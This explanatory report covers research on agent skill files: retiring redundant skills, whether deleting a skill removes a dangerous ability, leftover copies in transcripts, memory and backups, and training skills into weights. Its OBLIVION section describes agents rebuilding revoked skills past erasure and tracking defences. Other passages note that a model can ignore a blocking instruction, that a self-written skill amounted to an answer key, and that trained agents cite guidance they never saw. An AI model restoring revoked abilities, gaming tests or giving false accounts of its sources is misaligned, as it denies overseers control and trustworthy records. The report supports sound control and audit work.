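The researchers drew 3,000 public skills at random and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write a task for each one. Each task stated a goal but left out what the skill teaches, and came with a hidden list of items for grading the result. The researchers dropped tasks that agents couldn't carry out as written and tasks on which Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, did too well without the skill. After further losses, 1,251 skills remained. Another model then picked out the graded items that required information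 from the skill. U is the average share of those items, from 0 to 1, that an agent got right without the skill, and A is the same average with the skill.

The team measured U and A for Qwen3.6-27B and three other open-weight models, and used these scores to define three states. The counts below are for Qwen3.6-27B on the 844 skills whose tasks passed a further check.

| State | With the skill | Without it | Skills | Effect of deletion |
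|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internalized | A at least 0.7 | U at least 0.7 | 271 | The agent can still do the task |
| Working | A at least 0.7 | U below 0.4 | 198 | The agent loses most of the ability |
| Uncovered | A below 0.4 | U below 0.4 | 73 | The agent fails as before |

Most of the other 302 skills had at least one score between the two thresholds.

Many existing rules for retiring skills use only the gain, A − U, which Wang and colleagues show can't work. For 18 of the skills, the agent scored 0 both with and without the skill. For another 82, it scored 1 both times. The gain is 0 in both cases, so a rule that considers only the gain has to treat all 100 skills alike. Retiring them all would wrongly certify that the model can do 18 tasks it fails with or without the skill, while keeping them all would leave 82 skills in the registry that the model doesn't need.

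The same argument applies to any measure that equals zero whenever A and U are equal. A rule based on such a measure gets the same input for a model that always fails as for one that always succeeds. Repeating the runs doesn't help, because it only confirms that the two scores are equal. One published rule, which retires a skill when the gain is within 0.1 of zero, would have wrongly retired 42 of the 73 uncovered skills.

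Wang and colleagues propose retiring a skill when U is at least 0.8, whatever the gain. But a high U can also mean that the task was easy and never required the skill. They therefore added a check, which they call a validity gate. A task counts only if at least one other model, w, does noticeably better on it with the skill:

A_w − U_w > 0.1 for at least one w

If another model benefits from the skill, the skill must contain something useful for the task. Only 52.6% of the tasks with an unaided score (U) of at least 0.8 passed this gate, so a high unaided score alone would have been misleading for almost half of them.

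Among the 844 skills that passed the gate, the new rule retired 209 of the 271 internalized skills and none of the uncovered ones. The zero follows from the definition of an uncovered skill, which has a U below 0.4. For a fairer test, the team took skills with two tasks each, determined the state from one task and applied the rule to the other. The new rule retired uncovered skills in 14% of cases, compared with 45% for the rule based on the gain. This comparison is based on only 29 decisions.

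The team also tested the rule on SkillsBench. The rule selected 18 skills, and after the team deleted them, the average score rose by 0.2 points, well within the range of chance. Deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points. However, the 18 skills belonged to only 17 of the 81 tasks, so the 0.2-point change is compatible with an average loss of up to about 11 points on those 17 tasks.

Like SkillsBench, this collection probably contains fewer internalized skills than an ordinary library, because Wang and colleagues dropped 859 skills that Qwen3.6-27B did too well without. When they wrote new tasks for 115 of the dropped skills and kept the easy tasks, U reached 0.8 for 69.6% of those skills.

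### Different models, different results

Whether an agent can do without a skill depends on the model. Across the four models, the rule retired 37% of the skills for at least one model but kept them for another. The verdicts for any two models differed on 14% to 23% of skills. Repeating one model's runs changed its verdict on only 5% to 9%, so chance explains little of the difference between models.

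A company can't assume that a stronger model needs fewer skills. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, a model's overall strength explained 0.4% of the variation in U, while the match between a particular model and a particular skill explained 15%. Of the skills that the rule retired for one model, between 19% and 32% were working skills for another. Deleting a file that one agent can do without could therefore remove most of another agent's ability.

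How much ability remains also depends on the harness. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reran the 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in three harnesses, this time telling agents to use the skills when they had them. In the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.5 passed 43.7% of the tasks with skills and 24.1% without them. In Codex, the same model passed 42.2% without skills. Someone who lost the skills in OpenCode could therefore recover 18.0 of the 19.5 lost percentage points by switching to Codex.

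Without skills, the small model Qwen3.5-27B passed 2.3% of the tasks in Codex but 13.4% in OpenCode. A tester who used only Codex might have concluded that the model had almost none of the ability.

### Removing a dangerous ability

These studies measure whether skills are useful. Applying their results to dangerous abilities is an inference, and it reverses the goal. A high U is good for a maintainer who deletes a redundant file, because the ability survives, but bad for someone who deletes a skill for breaking into computers to get rid of that ability.

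A high U on a valid task shows that the agent has the ability, because it has just used it. A low U is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because it shows only that the agent failed under the conditions of the test. The model might have succeeded in another harness, with a better prompt or with more time, or it might have refused the task or not tried hard.

A low score without a skill can understate how much ability remains, as one SkillsBench task suggests. Agents had to identify places at risk of flooding from river flow records, and they passed in 68.5% of runs with the skill and 1.9% without it. The skill specified a statistical distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard Log-Pearson Type III, and explained how to call the relevant functions. The method is public and well known, so the models had probably encountered it in training but didn't choose it. A user who knew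 its name might recover much of the lost ability with a one-sentence hint, though Li and colleagues didn't test this. Their benchmark also blocks internet access for tasks that supply their own data, so agents on those tasks can't look up a missing method.

The thresholds in *Beyond Gain* are also too generous for this purpose. Its working skills are the ones for which deletion does most, and they make up only 23% of the 844. Even for these, U can be almost 0.4. An attacker who can keep trying needs a much lower success rate than that. If an agent breaks into a system in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

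1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

For an agent that issues refunds, a 5% success rate would be useless. For one that attacks computers, it could be enough.

### Whether the agent can replace the skill

An agent that has lost a skill might write a new one. Li and colleagues tested this with three combinations of model and harness. In one session, the agent read the task, explored its environment and wrote skills for that kind of work. It had been told not to solve the task itself. In a new session, the agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

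| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Original skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skills. Li and colleagues examined logs from Codex and Gemini CLI and found that in 10 of 12 cases the agent never looked at the new skills. The lower scores seem to support premise 4, since the agents couldn't restore what they had lost, but those 10 failures can't be used to judge how well the skills were written.

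The Claude Code runs had another problem, because the agent had to write the skill and solve the task in the same trial. On a task about converting a 3D model, the agent produced and checked a correct file while it was still preparing the skill. It had been instructed not to solve the task, so it left the file in a temporary folder. The run counted as a failure even though the agent had shown it could do the task.

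Some self-written skills were wrong. One included a unit conversion that put the answer off by a factor of a thousand, and the agent applied it without question. Li and colleagues later changed that task's test to accept this reading of the data. The clearest success was also suspect, because the agent had written the skill inside the environment where the test would take place, and the skill amounted to an answer key for that one task.

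The newer models that Guo and colleagues tested also left out valuable expert knowledge when they wrote from a topic alone. But they had no tasks to practise on, so they couldn't try things out and write down what worked, as a person who had lost a manual would.

Several systems now let agents write their own skills. *SkillSmith* (2026) has an agent attempt practice tasks, check its results with an evaluator and report on each task, noting pitfalls and a more efficient method. It then writes a skill from these reports. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), an agent writes a skill and tests it before adding it to its library, and a failed test can trigger a rewrite.

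*SkillFocus* reports large gains from revising skills with feedback, which is a reason not to treat the poor SkillsBench results as a limit. It doesn't directly test whether an agent can rebuild a deleted skill. Feedback may also be easy to get for some dangerous tasks. For example, an agent trying to break into a computer finds out immediately whether a password works.

The agent may not need to write anything if a similar skill is public. Cheng and colleagues took the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill and searched 37,596 public skills for substitutes, excluding copies of the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the OpenClaw harness passed 29.0% of these tasks without a skill and 44.9% with the original. With the substitute that a model ranked as most relevant, it passed 40.6%. When the team chose among the top five substitutes by comparing the steps each one supported with those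 the task required, the pass rate matched the original's 44.9%. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, that method recovered about three quarters of the gain from the original skill.

Deleting a company's copy of a common skill may achieve little if the agent can install another from a public registry. Private know-how, such as the company's approval limit, is harder to replace.

### A test for removal

None of the studies discussed here was designed to show that deleting a skill had removed a dangerous ability, but their methods and mistakes suggest what such a test should include.

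A test of what an agent can do without a skill should begin with a clean environment. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's memory can contain the same know-how as its skills. Their benchmark, *SkillBuffBench*, has a published design but no results yet. For each run without memory, they create a new workspace and session, share no history or cache with earlier runs, and either turn memory off or give the agent an empty store. Without such precautions, an agent could pass by reading its notes from an earlier run with the skill, and the tester would wrongly attribute the result to the model's weights.

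The tester also has to show that the test can detect the ability. If the agent fails without the skill, the tester should restore the skill and run the same tasks again. If the agent still fails, the tasks may be too hard or broken, and the first failure doesn't show that the ability was removed. Wang and colleagues' validity gate guards against tasks that are too easy when U is high, but a removal test needs this check for tasks that are too hard or broken when U is low.

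The tester should then try to make the agent succeed by running it in several harnesses, allowing more time and internet access where safe, and giving it hints that a knowledgeable user could supply. The tester should also let the agent write a replacement skill, practise with it and search for public ones. If the model refuses a task, the tester should record a refusal rather than a lack of ability, since a differently worded request might succeed. For an open-weight model, the test should include some further training on related tasks, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

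A convincing result also takes many attempts. If an agent fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate p still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

SkillsBench uses three attempts for each task and condition, and with three attempts p is 63%. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring p below 5%, and about 300 to bring it below 1%.

Those attempts should cover many different tasks. Wang and colleagues estimated that their rule misjudged 16.1% of skills when an agent ran one task three times, and 11.4% when it ran three different tasks once each. For a dangerous ability, the tester should report the best result from any method as well as the average, because an attacker would use the method that worked. The tester also has to repeat the whole test for every new model, since a low score for the old one is weak evidence about its successor.

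If U stays high in such a test, deleting more skill files won't lower it. A company that wants its agent to stop issuing refunds would do better to take away the payment tool. When an ability needs only general tools, such as a command line, the company has to restrict those tools or change the model's weights.

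## What a deployed system keeps after a skill is deleted

A removal test starts from an empty workspace, but once a company's refund agent has run for a year and handled thousands of refunds, much of the refund skill's content has spread into logs, notes and backups. If the company deletes the skill's folder, the model's weights may still supply some of the know-how, and the agent may be able to look up the rest. To satisfy Premise 4, the company has to find and delete the copies as well as the file.

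### Where copies collect

A residual copy is any leftover material from which a person or an agent could rebuild a deleted skill. It can be incomplete. For example, the refund skill's approval limit could survive as one line in the agent's memory, such as "ask Maria before refunding more than 200 euros".

The most immediate copies of a deleted skill are in sessions that are already running. According to *Extend Claude with skills*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the harness puts an opened skill into the conversation as a single message and doesn't read the file again. An agent that opened the refund skill at eleven still has the instructions in its context after an administrator deletes the file at noon. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary but attaches up to 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, which is more than enough for the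 whole refund skill.

Claude Code saves a plain-text transcript of each session. Anthropic says the transcript includes anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, and can also contain tool definitions. By default, Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days, but it keeps those from the Claude desktop app indefinitely unless someone sets a limit. The 30-day schedule doesn't apply to the notes in the agent's memory.

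An agent may write small helper scripts while working, and Claude Code can keep them in a folder for temporary files. The command `claude purge` deletes a project's transcripts and memory but not this folder, so an administrator who runs it could delete the log of how the agent wrote a refund script while leaving the script in place.

Version history also keeps a copy of a deleted skill, so the rollback feature that undoes bad edits can restore a skill the company deleted on purpose. Backups and archives can bring it back too.

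Other people may also have the skill. An administrator can upload a skill once for a whole organization, and Anthropic says it then loads in Claude Code for everyone who signs in with their Claude account. If someone turns a skill off on the claude.ai website, each machine removes its copy when it next checks for changes, about every 10 minutes during use and every 40 when idle. A laptop that can't reach the website keeps loading its existing copy. People often reuse public skills by copying the folder, and those copies can't be turned off centrally.

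### Disabling, unlisting and deleting

Unlisting a skill removes it from a list that a model or person chooses from, but anyone who knows its name or has a copy may still be able to use it. Disabling a skill stops the harness from loading it but leaves the file in place. Deleting a skill removes the file. Claude Code and Codex offer versions of all three, according to Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation.

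| Action | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Unlist | A line in the metadata hides the skill from the model, but a person can still run it by name | A setting stops the model from choosing the skill by itself, but a person can still call it by name |
| Disable | A setting hides the skill from the model and the menu, and running it by name gives an error | An entry in the configuration file turns the skill off after a restart |
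| Delete | Someone deletes the folder, and the skill leaves the list during the current session | Someone deletes the folder, and Codex normally detects the change |

Unlisting or disabling a skill leaves its text on the disk, where an agent could open it with its file-reading tool unless a permission rule prevents that. If the model tries to run an unlisted skill, Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model not to reproduce the skill's steps another way, but the model can ignore that instruction.

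A deleted skill can also come back. If a user deletes the folder of a skill that Claude Code downloaded from claude.ai, Claude Code downloads it again at the next check. When a personal skill and a project skill share a name, Claude Code runs the personal one, so deleting the personal skill can bring an older project version into use. Codex can list both skills when two share a name. Its setting for disabling a skill specifies the path of one file, so disabling one skill presumably leaves the other active.

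Claude Code's `/verify` skill starts a program to check that a change works. If it has no saved instructions for doing this, it works out the steps and writes the successful ones to a new skill file, which later runs and other agents follow. If a team deletes this file, the next check may create a similar one.

Many skills arrive in plugins, packages that can also contain tools and connections to outside services. OpenAI says that uninstalling a plugin from Codex removes the package but leaves its apps installed until the user manages them in ChatGPT. It also warns administrators that disabling an app doesn't necessarily remove the plugin's skills. Disconnecting an app doesn't automatically delete old conversations, saved files or memories, according to OpenAI's help page. Anthropic says that Claude Code deletes a plugin's own data folder by default when the user uninstalls the plugin from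 the last place it is installed.

The first of these is the most worrying for the refund agent. If one plugin supplied both the skill and the payment connection, uninstalling the plugin could remove the approval limit but leave the connection in place. The shortened camera skills failed in a similar way.

### Rebuilding a revoked skill

*OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an agent can rebuild a deleted skill from what remains. The paper uses the term "operational skill unlearning" for preventing this. The approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and aims to stop a deployed agent from using its ordinary tools to restore a revoked skill.

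They describe a rebuilding as a sequence

w = (s, t₁, …, tₘ, k, e)

where s is a residual copy, each t is a step that transforms it, k is the place where the result ends up, and e is an effect that a program can check. In the refund example, s might be an old transcript, the transforming step a summary, k the skills folder and e the existence of a new refund skill. None of the early steps looks dangerous, because agents read and summarize old logs for many good reasons. Shan and colleagues count a rebuilding as successful only if the check finds the effect, so an agent that merely reads the transcript or discusses the old skill hasn't succeeded.

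Their main benchmark has 160 cases. In 88, which they call attacks, the sequence restores a skill or produces one of its effects. Another 64 are useful tasks that a defence should allow, and eight are harmless tasks that closely resemble attacks.

The first of the defence's two parts is coordinated erasure, which covers six kinds of store: the skill registry, the agent's searchable memory, the file system, transcripts, tool definitions and a "behavior gate", which is so far only a placeholder. For each store, a small program finds material about the revoked skill and prepares a deletion that it can still undo. If any preparation fails, a coordinator cancels those already made. If a failure comes later, when only some of the deletions are complete, a log records what happened. Without this coordination, a company could clear the registry, fail to clear the memory and believe that it had finished.

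The second part is meant to catch what the search misses. It lets the agent read old material but labels anything derived from the revoked skill. If the agent summarizes a labelled transcript and turns the summary into a script, both carry the label too. Before labelled material reaches a place where it would become permanent or usable, such as a skill registry or long-term memory, the system uses fixed rules to decide whether to block the action or only record it.

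Shan and colleagues compared the full method against no defence and against an earlier, narrower set of fixed rules. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates they published.

| Defence | Successful attacks, of 88 | Useful tasks passed, of 64 | Cases blocked, of 160 | Cases only recorded, of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 (1.0) | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier static rules | 66 (0.75) | 63 | 13 | 9 |
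| Full method | 10 (0.114) | 64 | 13 | 73 |

The last two columns raise a doubt about whether all the attacks counted as failed were actually stopped. The full method blocked no more cases than the static rules did, and an action that the system only records still goes ahead. Yet the static rules blocked or recorded 22 cases, the same as the number of attacks that failed. The full method blocked or recorded 86, which equals the 78 failed attacks plus the eight harmless near-misses. In a second set of 40 cases, 30 of them attacks, the full method blocked nothing and recorded 24 cases, and 24 attacks failed.

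The most likely explanation is that the benchmark counts an attack as failed once the system has flagged it, even if nothing stopped it. This is an inference from the published rates, and the erasure may have prevented some of the attacks. Shan and colleagues caution that recording an action is not evidence of enforcement in a live system, and they attribute the improvement to broader handling of the sequences rather than to more blocking. If the inference is right, 0.114 mostly measures how often the system failed to notice an attack. At a company that used the same settings, the system could record that a refund skill had been rebuilt without having stopped it.

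### What the success rate of 1.0 means

The success rate without a defence also needs careful interpretation. Shan and colleagues planted the residual copies, and for each attack case they specified in advance the revoked skill, the material left behind, the route from one to the other and the effect to check. They simulated the effects, recording a registry change or an outside action only as a line in a log file. They also ran a version in which a DeepSeek model wrote the agent's responses and plans, but fixed programs still calculated all the scores.

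A rate of 1.0 under these conditions shows that an agent can rebuild a deleted skill when enough material remains and the agent uses it. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary deletion leaves enough material, or how often an agent would rebuild a skill without being asked. To estimate either, researchers would have to delete skills from systems in daily use and observe the agents afterwards.

The benchmark is more informative about the harm of erasing too much. Shan and colleagues tested 128 harmless tasks that resemble the restoration of a skill, such as summarizing an archive or moving tool definitions to a new format. With no defence, 84.4% passed. With the full method, 74.2% passed, so its perfect score on the 64 useful tasks doesn't carry over to harder ones. A strict version, which combined aggressive erasure with tracking of derived material, blocked 79.7% and let only 18.8% pass.

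Other defences also struggled to stop attacks without blocking useful tasks. Task Shield, which checks whether each action serves the user's goal, stopped all 88 attacks in the main benchmark but failed all 64 useful tasks. ClawGuard, which checks actions at the boundary of tools and registries, passed the useful tasks but let 45.5% of the attacks through.

Strict erasure would also destroy the transcripts an auditor needs to check whether the agent got approval for last month's large refunds, and these scores don't measure that loss. A company can often avoid this problem by moving old transcripts to storage that the agent can't read. The copies still exist, but the agent can't use them unless someone restores its access.

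### The comparison with uninstalled software

Shan and colleagues compare deleting a skill to uninstalling software. They cite research on Android phones which found that removed apps could leave behind files, databases and records that work like permissions, and that other apps could later use these to steal passwords or read private data. Harmful apps also stayed on phones after security software detected them, and moved to other app markets after one market removed them. Similarly, when a registry unlists a skill, the copies people have already made remain.

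Research on software installation suggests that a remedy must do what an installer does to remove a component safely, which is to identify it exactly, know what depends on it, and find everything that nothing else uses any more. Package managers can do this because programs declare their dependencies in a fixed format, but skills mostly don't. For example, a memory note that repeats the refund limit contains no reference to the file it came from, so no program can find the note by following links.

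The comparison also understates the danger in one respect. A leftover database doesn't normally recreate the app that made it, but a language model may need only half a page of old instructions to write a working skill.

### What a deletion record must show

A company that says a skill is gone should be able to produce a record of where it looked. An invented record for the refund skill could look like this:

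| Place | Found | Action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' machines | 14 copies, two of them edited | Turned off at the source; removal confirmed on 13 machines | One copy on a laptop that is offline |
| Running sessions | Three that had opened the skill | Ended | None found |
| Transcripts | 212 with text from the skill | Moved out of the agent's reach | All 212, for auditors, until June |
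| Agent's memory | Two notes on approval limits | Deleted | None found |
| Temporary files | One script that calculates refunds | Deleted | None found |
| Payment tool's definition | The 200-euro rule | Kept deliberately | The rule |
| Git history and backups | Every earlier version | Access restricted | All versions, until the backups expire |

The record has to identify the skill by its content, because unrelated skills often share a name. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, does this without leaving another copy of the deleted instructions in the record. A hash finds only exact copies, so the search also has to cover distinctive phrases and figures from the skill, and a person has to judge the results. Someone other than the operator of the deletion software should repeat the search, because a log of completed deletions omits any copies the software missed.

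The record should also include a test of the agent in its real environment, with its usual tools, memory and files. Suppose the agent completed 90% of refunds correctly with the skill and completes 20% without it in a clean workspace. If it still completes 65% in the real system after the deletion, something else in that system is adding up to 45 of the 70 percentage points that the deletion should have removed. Some of this may come from harmless material, such as customer records, so the tester has to read the transcripts to see what the agent used. The tester should also check whether the agent wrote a new skill during the test.

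Even a good result covers only the places someone searched, on the date of the search. The company in the example can say it has withdrawn the refund skill from 13 machines, but it can't say the skill is gone until the offline laptop reconnects.

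## Training written skills into the weights

A company that deletes its refund skill from every disk and backup may still have the content in the model's weights, if somebody trained the model on it. Premise 5 assumes that this doesn't happen. Yet several research teams now train skills into the weights on purpose, and they call this skill internalization. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers this and other ways of moving know-how between models, reusable artifacts such as skill files, and harnesses.

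### Context distillation

The basic method is context distillation, which is older than the skill format. Llama 2-Chat, for example, answered questions under a safety instruction and was then fine-tuned on its own answers with the instruction removed. To train a skill into the weights, a "teacher" model gets the task and the skill, while a "student" model gets only the task and is trained to do what the teacher did. The two are often copies of the same model.

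Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, write the two contexts as

c⁺ = (p, s, τ) for the teacher and c⁻ = (p, τ) for the student,

where p is the prompt with the task, s is the skill and τ is everything that has happened in the run so far. The teacher writes its reasoning and actions from c⁺. Training then adjusts the student's weights, θ, to minimize

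L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log π_θ(yₜ | c⁻, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here yₜ is the teacher's t-th token, y₍<ₜ₎ is the sequence of tokens before it, and T is the number of tokens. π_θ is the probability the student gives the teacher's token. The loss is low when the student, without the skill, gives the teacher's tokens a high probability.

Suppose a customer wants 240 euros back, and the agent either asks for approval or pays at once. We treat each action as one token to keep the arithmetic short.

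| | Asks for approval | Pays at once |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with the refund skill | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Student before training | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Student after ideal training | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Over many demonstrations, the student's average loss starts at

−(0.9 · ln 0.2 + 0.1 · ln 0.8) = 1.47

and falls to 0.33, the lowest value possible with this teacher, when its probabilities equal the teacher's. The company can then delete the skill, and the agent will still ask for approval nine times out of ten. Most teams also discard demonstrations that failed. If a check throws out the refunds that the teacher paid without approval, every remaining demonstration asks first, and the student can become more reliable than its teacher.

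The formula contains the teacher's behaviour but not the text of the skill, so a rule that never affects a demonstration leaves nothing for the student to learn. If no customer in the demonstrations asks for payment to a stranger's account, the student probably won't learn that such payments are prohibited. None of the studies discussed here tested this, but the shortened camera skills lost their consent rules for a similar reason.

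### The main variants

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, withdraw skills gradually during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks and the actions from successful attempts become more likely. Training runs in N_S stages, and at stage s the model may have at most

M = N · (N_S − s) / (N_S − 1)

of the N skill files, rounded up. With six files and three stages, the limits are six, three and zero. Every ten training steps, the software tests the model on tasks related to each file, with and without skills. It drops the files that no longer help and ranks the rest by how much they help. This helpfulness first rose, as the model learned to use the files, and then fell back towards zero.

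The gradual schedule made a large difference on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. After training, the smaller of the two models tested, with 3 billion parameters, completed 86.3% of tasks with the skills and 87.9% without them. When the team kept all six files throughout training, the score fell by 12.3 points once the files were removed. It fell by 13.7 points when the software withdrew files on schedule but chose them at random.

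In *SIRI*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model write the skills as well. After some ordinary reinforcement learning, the model summarizes its own successful runs as short pieces of advice. It then attempts the same tasks with and without this advice, and training copies only the actions that seem to have benefited. For each token, a gate decides whether to copy it at all:

G = 1[z = 1] · 1[Δ > 0] · 1[action]

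Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The first is true if the run used skills. The second is true if runs with skills earned a higher average return than runs without them on the same task, Δ being the difference. The third is true if the token belongs to an action that the agent carried out, so the model's reasoning is never copied. The tokens that pass the gate receive a weight, which enters the loss:

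κ = G · max(A, 0) / (Ā₊ + ε)

L = −(1/Z) · Σ κ · log p

A is the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better it turned out than comparable actions. Ā₊ is the average of the positive advantages, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and Z is the number of tokens with a positive weight. As before, p is the probability that the model without the skill gives to the token.

If runs with skills earn 0.6 on average and runs without them earn 0.4, Δ is 0.2 and the gate opens. Two equally long actions with advantages of 1.5 and 0.5 then get weights of about 1.5 and 0.5, while an action with a negative advantage gets zero. If the runs without skills had earned 0.7, training would have copied nothing. *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (Feng, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loss for agents that browse websites. The system joins short action sequences from earlier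 attempts into complete solutions and trains the model to reproduce them.

*SkillCore* (Yi Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) started with 3.35 million agent trajectories from users and kept those in which the agent had loaded a skill and then acted. (The formula for context distillation above comes from a different paper, whose first author is Jinlin Liu.) From a selection of 44,960, Claude Opus 4.8 picked out successful runs that had applied a widely useful skill, such as a method for debugging. The software then removed the call to the skill, its text, the agent's remarks about it and any later look at its files, but kept the agent's other actions. This produced 10,037 edited trajectories, and the team fine-tuned models on those that were short enough.

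*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distils a whole harness, including its skills, memory, tools and automatic checks, into a student model. A harness may offer tools that the student won't have later, so the student can't simply copy what an agent did inside it. The student works in a minimal harness with a single command-line tool, while a second model, the reviewer, reads guidance adapted from the full harness. Before each step, the reviewer either passes the student's proposal or replaces it with a corrected one that the minimal harness can execute. The student then trains on the accepted steps. The student was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and the reviewer was the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

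### Task results with and without the file

The table gives success rates from four of these experiments. "Before" means before the training meant to internalize the skills. In the SIRI row, the model had already had some reinforcement learning at that point.

| Experiment | Before, without the guidance | Before, with it | After, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL0, household tasks, 3B model | 17.6% | 23.8% | 87.9% |
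| SIRI, online shopping | 71.9% | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| Plain context distillation, household tasks, 4B model | 39.4% | 67.5% | 83.9% |
| Harness-Zero, average of three tests | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

In each case, the trained model did better without the guidance than the earlier model had done with it, so the strong version of premise 5, that the weights never acquire the ability, is false for these models.

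The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the written skills, because models also learn a lot from practice on the same kind of task. In SKILL0, a model that went through similar reinforcement learning without any skills reached 78.2%, so the skills account for roughly ten points of the final score. Jinlin Liu and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning without skills reached 92.0% on household tasks, beating both plain context distillation and their own run of SKILL0 (81.0%). A high score without the skill file therefore doesn't prove that the model's know-how came from that file.

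Harness-Zero offers better evidence that written guidance itself can move into the weights. On a chemistry test of working out which molecules could produce a given product, the untrained student scored 12%. It scored 11% after training on steps that GPT-5.6 Sol had reviewed without the guidance, and 30% when the reviewer had the guidance. That is still below the 38% the untrained student reached inside the full harness, which supplied chemical knowledge and a validation tool. On the other two tests, on spreadsheets and everyday apps, the trained student scored 5.0 and 10.7 points higher than the untrained student in the full harness. Ye and colleagues conclude that procedures are easier to internalize than deep knowledge of a subject.

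They also checked individual habits. For each behaviour pattern in the full harness, they found the tasks on which the untrained student showed the pattern in that harness but not in the minimal one. They then counted how often the trained student showed it on those tasks in the minimal harness. The recovery rate averaged 82.3% across 28 patterns and ranged from 40% to 100%.

| Pattern | Recovered |
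|---|---|
| Inspect a workbook before editing it | 32 of 32 tasks |
| Validate molecules with the chemistry program RDKit | 60 of 60 |
| Protect cells that were already filled in | 24 of 26 |
| List several sets of candidate molecules | 59 of 88 |
| Read back a change after making it | 6 of 12 |
| Retrieve complete pages of data | 21 of 53 |

The last two patterns came from a skill, and an agent that skips them can easily make mistakes without noticing. The average probably overstates the method's effect a little, because the team chose tasks on which the untrained student had failed to show the pattern, and the student might have shown it on some of them by chance in a second run. A developer who trains a skill into a model's weights can't assume that the model has learned every step.

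SkillCore's results are harder to compare with the others because a language model graded short continuations of old sessions, and the software replayed recorded tool results instead of running the tools. On a five-point scale, training raised the average grade of an 8-billion-parameter model by 54.4% and that of a 72-billion-parameter model by 16.0%, or by 24.8% with more data. The smaller model improved about as much on tasks whose skills were missing from its final training data, so training may have taught it to work better in general rather than teaching it the content of particular skills.

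### References to a skill that isn't there

Demonstrations made with a skill often mention the skill. For example, a teacher might write that it needs to create a file "according to the task guidance" and then create it. When the developer removes the skill from the training input, the student learns both to create the file and to cite guidance it cannot see. Jinlin Liu and colleagues call this context misalignment.

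The researchers tested two small models on household tasks, online shopping and grid puzzles, looking for references that lost their support when the skill was removed. Between 18.3% and 75.4% of the successful demonstrations contained at least one. After ordinary context distillation that changed all the weights, the models made such references in 12.2% to 46.0% of test trajectories. With LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights, the rate reached 79.8% in one case.

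Telling the teacher not to mention the skill made the problem worse. The share of affected demonstrations rose from 38.9% to 51.9% on 1,000 household tasks, partly because the teacher began to mention that instruction. Further reinforcement learning still left the rates at 69% to 86% of their earlier level, because the reward for finishing the task doesn't depend on whether a cited source exists.

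The team had more success with a small classifier that finds the offending sentences. It uses the model's internal representation of each sentence and how much more likely the sentence becomes when the skill is visible. Training then masks these sentences, so the student still receives them as input but isn't rewarded for producing them. Masking reduced context misalignment by 72.5% to 94.6%, with no clear loss of task success. In the shopping test with the smaller model, the rate fell from 46.0% to 3.4%. Masking random sentences gave a rate of 49.4%, so the benefit came from masking the sentences the classifier identified.

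These references can mislead anyone who reads an agent's reasoning. Suppose the refund agent writes that the company's skill requires approval above 200 euros. An auditor would assume that the agent had just read the skill, when it may be repeating a version that the company replaced last spring. If the company has deleted the skill, the same sentence could lead staff to spend days searching for a leftover file when the skill survives only in the weights. The log of files the agent opened is better evidence of whether it read the skill than what the agent writes.

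Masking makes the student's reasoning more accurate but also removes a clue to where its decisions come from. In one household task, the ordinary student went to a desk to look for a lamp and cited "the skills", although it had none. The student trained with masking went to the same desk and gave no source. This avoided the false statement, but a reader could not tell that a skill had shaped the decision. Jinlin Liu and colleagues are right that false references make an agent harder to audit, but a developer who masks them should keep a separate record of the skills used in training.

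SIRI may avoid much of this problem because it copies only actions. Gradually withdrawing the guidance also seems to help. In the team's run of SKILL0, only 2.9% of test trajectories referred to missing guidance.

### Why developers internalize skills

The simplest reason to train skills into the weights is to save tokens, since an agent that reads a skill must process its text again at every step for which it stays in the context. On the shopping test, the smaller SKILL0 model used about 940 tokens per step with skills and 490 without them. Ye and colleagues' student model used between 27% and 87% fewer input tokens per task than the untrained model did in the full harness. An agent with no library to search also avoids the delay of searching and can't retrieve the wrong skill.

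Reliability may matter more. The agent successfully loaded a skill and then acted in only 3.2% of the user trajectories that Yi Liu and colleagues collected. Those trajectories include tasks for which no skill would have helped, but the figure fits the earlier finding that agents often leave a relevant skill unopened. A model that has internalized a debugging method can apply it even when neither the user nor the agent looks for a skill file. Lu and colleagues go further, arguing that a model following a prompt is "executing skills, not learning them".

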